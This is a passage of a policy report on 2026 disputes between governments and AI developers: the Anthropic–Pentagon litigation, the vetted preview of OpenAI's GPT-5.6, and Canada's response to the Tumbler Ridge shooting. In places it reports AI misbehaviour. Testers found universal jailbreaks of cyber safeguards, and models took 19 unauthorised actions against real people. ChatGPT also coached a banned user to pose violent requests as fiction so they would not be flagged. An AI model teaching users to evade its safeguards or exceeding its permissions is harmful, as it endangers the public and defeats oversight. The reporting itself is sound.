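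The agreement also weakens the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic was uniquely risky. Officials said they feared a supplier that could make its model refuse a lawful military task. A company that runs its own safeguards in the cloud seems more able to do that than one that hands over a finished model and loses access to it. The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's safeguards for reasons that have little to do with the technology, either because it trusted OpenAI or because OpenAI had conceded that the government decides which lawful uses are acceptable.

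### "Very close"

The negotiations with Anthropic continued after the announcements. On Monday, March 2, Michael finished a four-page memo explaining why the company was a risk, and on Tuesday Hegseth signed the formal designation. On Wednesday morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." He said he hoped the new wording would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day.

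Government lawyers argued that the continued negotiations showed the dispute was about the contract rather than Anthropic's public statements. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, since Michael was about to sign a contract with a company that his own memo described as a "hostile party" that might sabotage military systems. She thought officials would probably have settled quietly with Anthropic once they had punished it in public. Michael may also have been using the designation as leverage in the negotiation, but that would not have been a lawful reason for it, because the law allows a designation only when it is necessary to reduce a security risk.

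### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's central claim was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The armed forces answer to an elected president and to laws passed by Congress, so on this view, an unelected supplier that forbids lawful uses is writing its own rules of war. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he still wanted Claude kept out of two kinds of them.

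In his memo, Michael recast this as a security issue. He called Claude a "black box" that Anthropic could fill with hidden biases or backdoors, and said the danger had grown during the negotiations for four reasons. Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law. At a December 4 meeting, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to either prohibition, which Michael described as an "approval role" in operations. The company had then taken its case to the press. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers.

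The strongest version of this argument holds even if Anthropic means no harm. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values, and a commander cannot know in advance how Claude will apply them to an unfamiliar order. If Claude refuses during an operation, a right to sue for breach of contract is no help. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, made a similar point after the August ruling against the department. He objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

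The evidence in Lin's court supported much less than Michael had claimed. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael told the court on March 17 that the company might interrupt a military operation, but his second declaration a week later discussed only the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Amodei had also assured officials before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question. By the end, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black-box model, and relied instead on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

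The Pentagon was free to buy a different model, and had good reason to if Anthropic's was unpredictable. But unpredictability does little to justify Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this part of his announcement.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation under it before Lin in San Francisco. Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 law on government purchasing, covers information technology more broadly. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under that section.

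| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | San Francisco | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic | Blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation, but speeds up the case | Exclusion under section 4713 continues |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Final judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Strikes down the section 3252 designation and makes the protection permanent |
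| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them |

In April the D.C. Circuit explained its refusal to intervene by comparing the harms. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a chronology of the case, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. Lin had compared the same interests two weeks earlier and given more weight to the constitutional injury. She saw little danger in her injunction because it did not make the Pentagon buy anything.

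The final rulings differ partly because the two statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, and that Congress was concerned with covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use, which is easier to apply to an American supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude. He also wrote that these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and that the argument over the military operation left the Pentagon unsure how Claude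 would behave.

The wording explains only part of the disagreement. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI. Lin also held that officials should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before they acted, while the majority thought prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards were enough.

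Lin's explanation of the motive is more convincing. Hegseth announced the punishment before his staff had written the reasons for it, and in the announcement he attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo lists the company's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The majority is more convincing in arguing that refusing a term is different from making a speech, since any buyer can decline to buy from a supplier who will not agree to its terms. But the government did more than decline to buy. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion, which resembles a purchasing decision far more than Hegseth's ban on contractors did.

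It is still difficult to say what "manipulate" means. If it covers restrictions that a supplier openly builds into its product, the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer, because every frontier model refuses some requests. There is little evidence against Anthropic if the word covers only secret interference. At the May hearing, the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*), and she dissented in September.

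On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split on the panel and the conflict between the two rulings also make a rehearing more likely.

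As of early December 2026, Lin has struck down the section 3252 designation of Anthropic, but the section 4713 designation remains in force. Lin refused the government's request to delay her permanent injunction by seven days. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The section 4713 ruling matters more for the Pentagon's purposes because it lets the department keep Claude out despite Lin's judgment.

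### The price of refusing

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and civilian agencies began cutting off access within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That was the company's own forecast, made to show how badly it needed relief, and the March injunction prevented most of the loss. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen.

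In return, Anthropic kept both prohibitions. Claude's terms never allowed the two uses, although the practical benefit depends on whether other suppliers' models do the same work with weaker limits. Anthropic also won a ruling that the government cannot use a security label to punish a critic, and other developers benefit from that ruling without sharing Anthropic's losses. The case also ended the ban on dealing with military contractors, which threatened far more of Anthropic's business than losing the Pentagon contract did.

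Refusing also brought Anthropic some unexpected allies. Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, including 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the September ruling "troubling" because it leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

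The break with the government was never complete. The National Security Agency was deploying Mythos by April, according to news reports cited by Lin, even though the agency is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a security risk. A developer with a model that officials badly want can evidently refuse one part of the government and keep working with others. A smaller company might have struggled to pay for two lawsuits at once.

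The dispute may have made the June order more likely, though this is speculation. Just Security noted that some observers suspected Commerce of singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon's designation, and that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. Kessler partly explained the order in his testimony, but he didn't say why other developers' models, which Anthropic says could reproduce Amazon's results, needed no licence.

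## What happens when the government asks before a model is released?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had no public users when the White House asked the company, in late June 2026, to limit its launch. OpenAI agreed, objected mildly in public, and released the model to everyone on July 9. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. (Officials may have made a similar request about Fable 5, but the accounts are unclear.)

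### From briefing to launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, including at Altman's White House meetings in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). These talks began before the Commerce order. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve customers one by one or to limit the launch to about 20 companies.

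The request came from ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Information reported that Altman told staff about it in a question-and-answer session on Wednesday, June 24, and said a limited preview was the best way to get GPT-5.6 widely released soon. A source told Axios that Altman discussed the model the same day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. In a memo on Thursday, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

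The preview opened on Friday, June 26. Customers could reach the model through Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock, among other routes, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more gently in public than Altman had in his memo. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company wrote that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it supplied names and the government gave feedback. The memo is probably the better guide to how much say officials had, because Altman wrote it for his own staff and had less reason to soften it. But both descriptions fit a process in which OpenAI proposed customers and officials could reject them.

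CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC (2026) that when the testers found a problem, OpenAI would either say how it planned to fix it or argue that the behaviour was worth keeping. He named Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross as the officials he had worked with. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and late that night the company announced a public launch for Thursday.

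### What OpenAI changed

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI made "many changes through the process", but he did not name any. The company's documents describe its safeguards at length but do not distinguish what officials asked for from what OpenAI had already planned. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the public release, credits "expert organizations" and trusted partners with testing the model's defences during the preview and does not mention CAISI.

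The most specific claim in that announcement is that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. We can learn little from this about the two weeks of government testing, because the comparison is with older models, not the version OpenAI previewed in June. The stronger safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI conceded that they would interfere with some harmless work, and it lets people whose requests are blocked retry with a less capable model.

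OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, explains the main new protection. As Sol writes an answer, a classifier monitors the model's internal activity for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If it detects one, the system pauses the answer while a second model checks the content against OpenAI's rules, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. On June 26, OpenAI had already described pausing answers for review, so officials probably did not prompt the basic design, though they may have persuaded the company to make it stricter.

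OpenAI also used automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially succeeded 10% of the time on a set of cybersecurity tasks, but stopped working after further repairs. Britain's AISI had much more success, finding universal jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

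Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could read OpenAI's exact rules and the safety model's reasoning, and could immediately see how the classifiers had judged each attempt. Even with that advantage, its results are hard to reconcile with how officials treated Fable 5. They had forced that model offline even though none of its testers, including AISI, had found a universal jailbreak before its launch. They then raised no public objection to the release of GPT-5.6, although AISI could still break its safeguards.

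Officials may have thought GPT-5.6 was less dangerous than Mythos 5 to begin with. OpenAI reported that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. But on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, Sol scored 73.5% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. That gap seems too small to explain such different treatment.

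### What cooperation bought

OpenAI and Anthropic both showed officials their models before launch, so OpenAI's early briefings set it apart less than they might seem to. The two companies differed more later on.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before launch | The government helped test the model and knew the planned date | Officials saw the model for about a month |
| Status when officials stepped in | Public for three days | Unreleased |
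| What officials wanted | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | A preview for approved companies only |
| The chief executive's answer | Amodei asked for more time and kept the model running | Altman agreed |
| Effect on the public | No access from June 12 to July 1 | A launch 13 days late |
| Public dissent | Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and rejected the standard behind it | OpenAI said the process should not become the "long-term default" |

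By agreeing, OpenAI avoided an export order and released GPT-5.6 worldwide, to foreigners as well as Americans. No existing customer lost access to a product. OpenAI also had some influence over which companies got the preview and when the preview ended, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate during a complete shutdown.

In return, OpenAI let officials vet its customers, though no law required it to, and set an example that officials could cite the next time they wanted a developer to wait. The company seems to have understood this. Altman opened a post on X with the words "Bad news". On June 26 the company warned that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it was accepting the arrangement only as a short-term step.

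His tone had changed by July 9. He told CNBC that the process was "very productive", that the government's technical ability was "impressive", and that having officials test models was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair, quick". He may well have been impressed, but he also had good reason to be polite, because he expected to take OpenAI's next model to the same officials soon.

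The two cases are a poor test of whether cooperation works better than resistance. Delaying a launch loses some sales, but withdrawing a model already in use also disrupts the customers who depend on it. Altman had just seen Commerce shut down a rival's models, a warning Amodei did not have on June 12. Officials also asked the two men for different things. OpenAI could expect its restrictions to end within weeks, while Amodei apparently heard no end date. OpenAI also had better political connections. Neither company tried the other's approach, so it is unclear whether Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing Fable 5, or whether OpenAI could have refused without being punished.

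### Is this a licence?

A White House official objected when Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official called the tests and meetings voluntary and pointed to the June 2 executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing.

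OpenAI's statements partly support this. The company said it chose the preview because it was "the strongest path to broader availability", and Altman called the talks collaborative. Commerce never sent OpenAI an order, and no statute required the company to wait for CAISI's results.

Critics reply that OpenAI could hardly have said no. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the use of export controls against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every later model. Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls it a "backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and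 Nolan. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, expects the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden.

Altman's memo is the critics' best evidence, because he wrote that the government was approving customers. Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant office to approve the model, which is also hard to reconcile with the White House's denial. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* goes further, citing a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Kessler's later testimony about the export bureau's "tools" made the threat fairly plain.

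The Center for American Progress also worries that officials could use this power to let the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, use a new model before an election, or to demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The think tank does not claim that either has happened. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it objects to a president having sole control and exercising it in secret.

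The White House is right about the law, but OpenAI was under the practical pressure that critics describe. Calling the process "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because someone who applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI could do none of these things. If officials had still been unhappy in July, it could have kept waiting or released the model without knowing how Commerce would respond.

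### The unpublished testing framework

On August 3 the White House said it had completed the testing framework by the executive order's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 White House staff went over the final version with those three, Meta, Nvidia and several other companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

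Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from people briefed on those meetings, who described them to Axios and Nolan:

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either of those last two conditions.
- For the 30-day review, officials want a version as close to the finished product as possible.
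- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- The sources could not say who the "trusted partners" are or whether foreign governments qualify.

Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more useful, because officials examine what the public will get. It also leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the officials find. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to satisfy the government over one bypass of Fable 5, so a serious problem found late in the 30 days could easily delay a launch.

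Nolan reads the limit on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, a month of restricted access would slow OpenAI's researchers in their work on the next model. OpenAI reported that they used GPT-5.6 during internal testing more than twice as heavily as they had ever used GPT-5.5. But the limit would also address a gap, since an unreleased model can do damage inside a company or escape from it, and one had recently been involved in hacks by OpenAI's own agents.

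The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can take a closed model offline, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied, so testing before release matters more for open models. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese releases that most worry the US government, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies probably wouldn't have volunteered for an American review anyway. Some American developers of open models fear the exclusion could lose them customers, who may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

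The executive order classified the cyber tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that allied governments and companies outside the meetings therefore had to guess at the terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to run the process, where people could see and question it.

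Officials have sound reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign spy could learn which abilities the government fears most. Neither is a reason to withhold which officials decide, how trusted partners are chosen, or what happens if a review takes more than 30 days.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. By early November, ONCD had written that it would not produce key documents after all, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

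### Keeping new models from British testers

The uncertainty about foreign governments soon caused trouble with Britain. On September 24, Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

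That is unlikely to have been the policy in June. AISI tested Fable 5 alongside US officials before its launch. It also completed several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 before the public release, and OpenAI made fixes in response, so AISI almost certainly had access to the model before CAISI had finished with it.

A short delay could still have had some value. If a model can find unknown flaws in American government software, officials would want to repair them before anyone else, even an ally, has the model. They might also have been uneasy about AISI's methods. Nolan reported that in cyber tests in July, AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key safeguards, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. But the official did not give this as a reason, and the request had an obvious drawback. AISI had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's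 safeguards before the model's public release, and a developer that kept its next model from AISI would lose the chance to fix such weaknesses before launch.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" while it coordinated with the government on wider access. This was much the same arrangement as OpenAI's preview in June, although Commerce had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models months earlier. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither outlet established whether OpenAI had withheld a model.

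The administration dropped the request within weeks. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters described the change as a softer stance on international safety work, but the administration was becoming firmer with developers at home. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force had said that they must report security incidents involving their models.

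## How have developers answered demands from governments outside Washington?

In February 2026 the Canadian government asked OpenAI why it had not warned the police about a user who went on to kill eight people. The user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and brother at home on February 10, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban the week after the shooting and reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police at the time.

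ChatGPT stayed online throughout the talks that followed, so unlike Anthropic in June, OpenAI was not bargaining to get a product back. Ministers also had little law to use against the company, though they could embarrass it and threaten to legislate. Canada was the only G7 country with neither a digital safety regulator nor an online harms law, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy brief that two McGill University researchers sent ministers that month.

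### One day's notice

On Monday, February 23, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's senior safety team to Ottawa for the next day. He wanted the team to explain its safety protocols and how serious a threat had to be before staff escalated it, according to *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026). Solomon brought the ministers of justice, public safety and culture to the meeting.

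They came out unhappy. Solomon told reporters he had not heard "any substantial new safety protocols outside of some changes to their model" (MobileSyrup, 2026). Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quotes his statement that Canadians expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly.

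A day is little time to get new promises approved, and safety staff can usually explain a past decision more easily than they can commit the company to a new policy. But OpenAI could have expected the question, because it had reviewed and banned the account eight months earlier and had contacted the police about it after the shooting.

Two days after the meeting, O'Leary, OpenAI's policy chief, wrote that the company had loosened its criteria for police referrals several months earlier. The ministers had left without hearing, or without accepting, that the rule they were complaining about had already changed. The delegation may have mentioned the change without the ministers counting it as new, or it may have explained it badly.

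### The letter of February 26

O'Leary addressed her letter to Solomon and copied in the three other ministers. She made four commitments:

- OpenAI would keep revising its criteria for police referrals, with advice from the Canadian government and experts.
- It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, which the ministers had asked for.
- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their own country or region, such as a local helpline.
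- The company would get better at detecting people who open new accounts after a ban, and would periodically reassess how sensitive its automated systems are to signs of violence.

In making the last commitment, OpenAI admitted that Van Rootselaar had used a second account even though the company already had a system for catching returning users. OpenAI found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

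This was much more than the ministers had heard on Tuesday, but only the police contact was clearly a new arrangement that somebody could later check. Most of O'Leary's other promises were to continue, expand or strengthen existing work, and she gave no deadlines. Solomon welcomed the commitments but objected that they came without "a detailed plan", according to Global News' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the commitments "cold comfort for the people in Tumbler Ridge".

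### When to tell the police

OpenAI decides in stages whether to refer a user to the police. An automated system flags an account, then human reviewers judge whether the user has broken the company's rules and whether the case is serious enough to refer. In June 2025 the reviewers banned Van Rootselaar for misusing ChatGPT "in furtherance of violent activities", but they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required.

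Someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot the target, means and timing, and the revised criteria allow for that. Suppose a user writes for weeks about killing classmates but names no school, weapon or date. Under the old standard, reviewers would probably have banned the account without referring it. Now they can refer it if they think violence may be imminent despite the missing details, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

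She evidently meant this as reassurance, but it raises an awkward question about the months before the shooting. If OpenAI had already adopted the looser criteria and then reviewed its recently banned accounts, it might have told the police about Van Rootselaar before February. However, O'Leary credited the company's "continued learnings" as well as the earlier change, so the criteria may not have reached their present form until after the attack. The letter does not show exactly what the rule was on a given date.

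A looser rule also means that the police will hear about more people who would never have hurt anyone. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, that lower mandatory thresholds could harm privacy, and that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their email. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, thought this was a bad comparison because chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". Mac is right that a chatbot differs from an email service, but the difference seems to matter more for what ChatGPT should say to a violent user than for when OpenAI should report one.

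In their brief, the McGill researchers warned ministers against starting with a duty to report, which raises constitutional problems and does not address earlier decisions about how a company designs its chatbot. They wanted Ottawa to require risk assessments and published safety plans, with an independent regulator to enforce them. Eby wanted a national standard for police referrals, with serious consequences for companies that ignored it.

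### Altman's call

Eby had refused to meet OpenAI's senior team and insisted on seeing Altman, the chief executive, according to CTV News. Solomon also asked for Altman and spoke to him by video on March 4, a day before Eby did.

Solomon's statement after the call included several measures that O'Leary had not offered. He said Altman had agreed to apply the new referral criteria retroactively, so staff would review cases they had already flagged and report any that met the criteria to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI would also give the government a report on its systems for identifying high-risk offenders and people who return after a ban, and would assess how to include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing in its reviews of high-risk cases involving Canadians. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body separate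 from the American CAISI, to examine what the company was doing.

OpenAI described the call more vaguely. A spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman had discussed stronger referral criteria and attention to local context, but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases (BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). OpenAI also declined to comment on the review to The Logic, although Solomon said Altman had told him it was already under way. The evidence for the most useful new promise therefore comes from Solomon's account of a private conversation.

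The offers became more specific as more senior people took part. The safety team mentioned changes to the model, the policy chief put four commitments in writing, and the chief executive apparently agreed to reopen old cases and submit a report. But BetaKit found that Altman's commitments closely mirrored O'Leary's, and seniority doesn't explain all of the difference. The ministers were also learning what to ask for. On February 24 they wanted "concrete" steps but publicly named few, while by March 4 they had a letter to examine and could ask about the cases it left out. OpenAI also had more time to prepare at each stage. Offering to search old cases probably did require Altman's authority, since it might show that staff had failed to report other dangerous users.

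### What OpenAI delivered

Solomon was still pressing the company in April. He said he had told its representatives to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", according to iNFOnews.ca. The table lists the status of each promise in early December 2026, as far as the public record shows.

| Promise | When OpenAI or Solomon announced it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Looser criteria for police referrals | February 26, though OpenAI had begun the change months earlier | In use, by OpenAI's account |
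| Direct contact with Canadian police | February 26, and again on March 4 for the RCMP | No public confirmation that it is working |
| Better detection of people who return after a ban | February 26 | OpenAI says it has improved detection |
| Review of cases already flagged | March 4, by Solomon's account | No published results |
| Report on the new detection systems | March 4 | No public report |
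| Canadian experts in case reviews | March 4, as something to assess | No announced decision |
| Examination by the Canadian AI Safety Institute | March 4 | Access by April 10, but no published findings |

On April 10, Solomon said the Canadian AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, and added that "we will get accountability" (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). The institute may have finished its work and advised him privately, as he originally asked. It describes its work as research, joint testing with other countries, and guidance for developers and the public. It is not a regulator, so if it found a weakness in OpenAI's procedures, Solomon would have to persuade the company to fix it.

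The promise about returning users looks harder to keep after a September report in the magazine Mother Jones. Mark Follman, its national affairs editor, reviewed large parts of the shooter's ChatGPT history. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Follman found that Van Rootselaar had used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the content and advised her to present violent requests as fiction or as hypothetical to avoid being flagged again. She did, and it gave her answers it had earlier refused to give.

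In effect, ChatGPT had taught a banned user to jailbreak it. She had also said in the conversation that OpenAI had already banned her, a very clear sign that she was a returning user. OpenAI has not told Follman whether it ever flagged the second account. If it did, the question is why the account stayed open. If it did not, the automated detection failed, and new criteria for human reviewers would not have affected that account.

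OpenAI has been less willing to hand over records of what happened. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for information about its policies and the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. By October 30 the company had asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

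OpenAI may think the commissioner has asked for too much. It also has reason to be careful because victims and their families are suing it and could use the documents. On September 21 the province also sued the company in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That will be difficult to prove, since a call in June 2025 would have come eight months before the attack and nobody knows what the police would have done. The lawsuits help explain why a company might readily promise ministers better procedures while fighting a regulator over its files.

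### The bill that followed

On June 10 Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It covers certain AI chatbots as well as social media, and would create a Digital Safety Commission that could audit companies, issue orders and impose penalties. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and be open about their "reporting thresholds in crisis situations" (Government of Canada, 2026).

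The bill does not appear to specify when a company must call the police. Section 51 would require emergency measures when a user is in crisis. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a critical opinion piece in the Epoch Times, describes these measures as referring people who intend to harm themselves or others to an appropriate crisis service. It notes that the bill does not define which service is appropriate, and suggests that this could include the RCMP. Under section 58(1), companies would have to disclose their criteria for passing dangerous conversations to the police, if they have any. A company could therefore keep a high threshold as long as it told the commission.

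That would still have helped in this case, because officials could have objected to OpenAI's threshold before the shooting if it had been published. They apparently did not know the threshold then, and Solomon had to summon the company to find out. British Columbia wanted more than the bill offered, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

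The bill had not become law by early December. A parliamentary committee began hearings in the week of November 16 and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill, but much of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of online hate. Geist also complained in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations. The government has a majority and can probably pass the bill, but OpenAI's promises to Canada remain voluntary until it does.

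### Italy's order against ChatGPT

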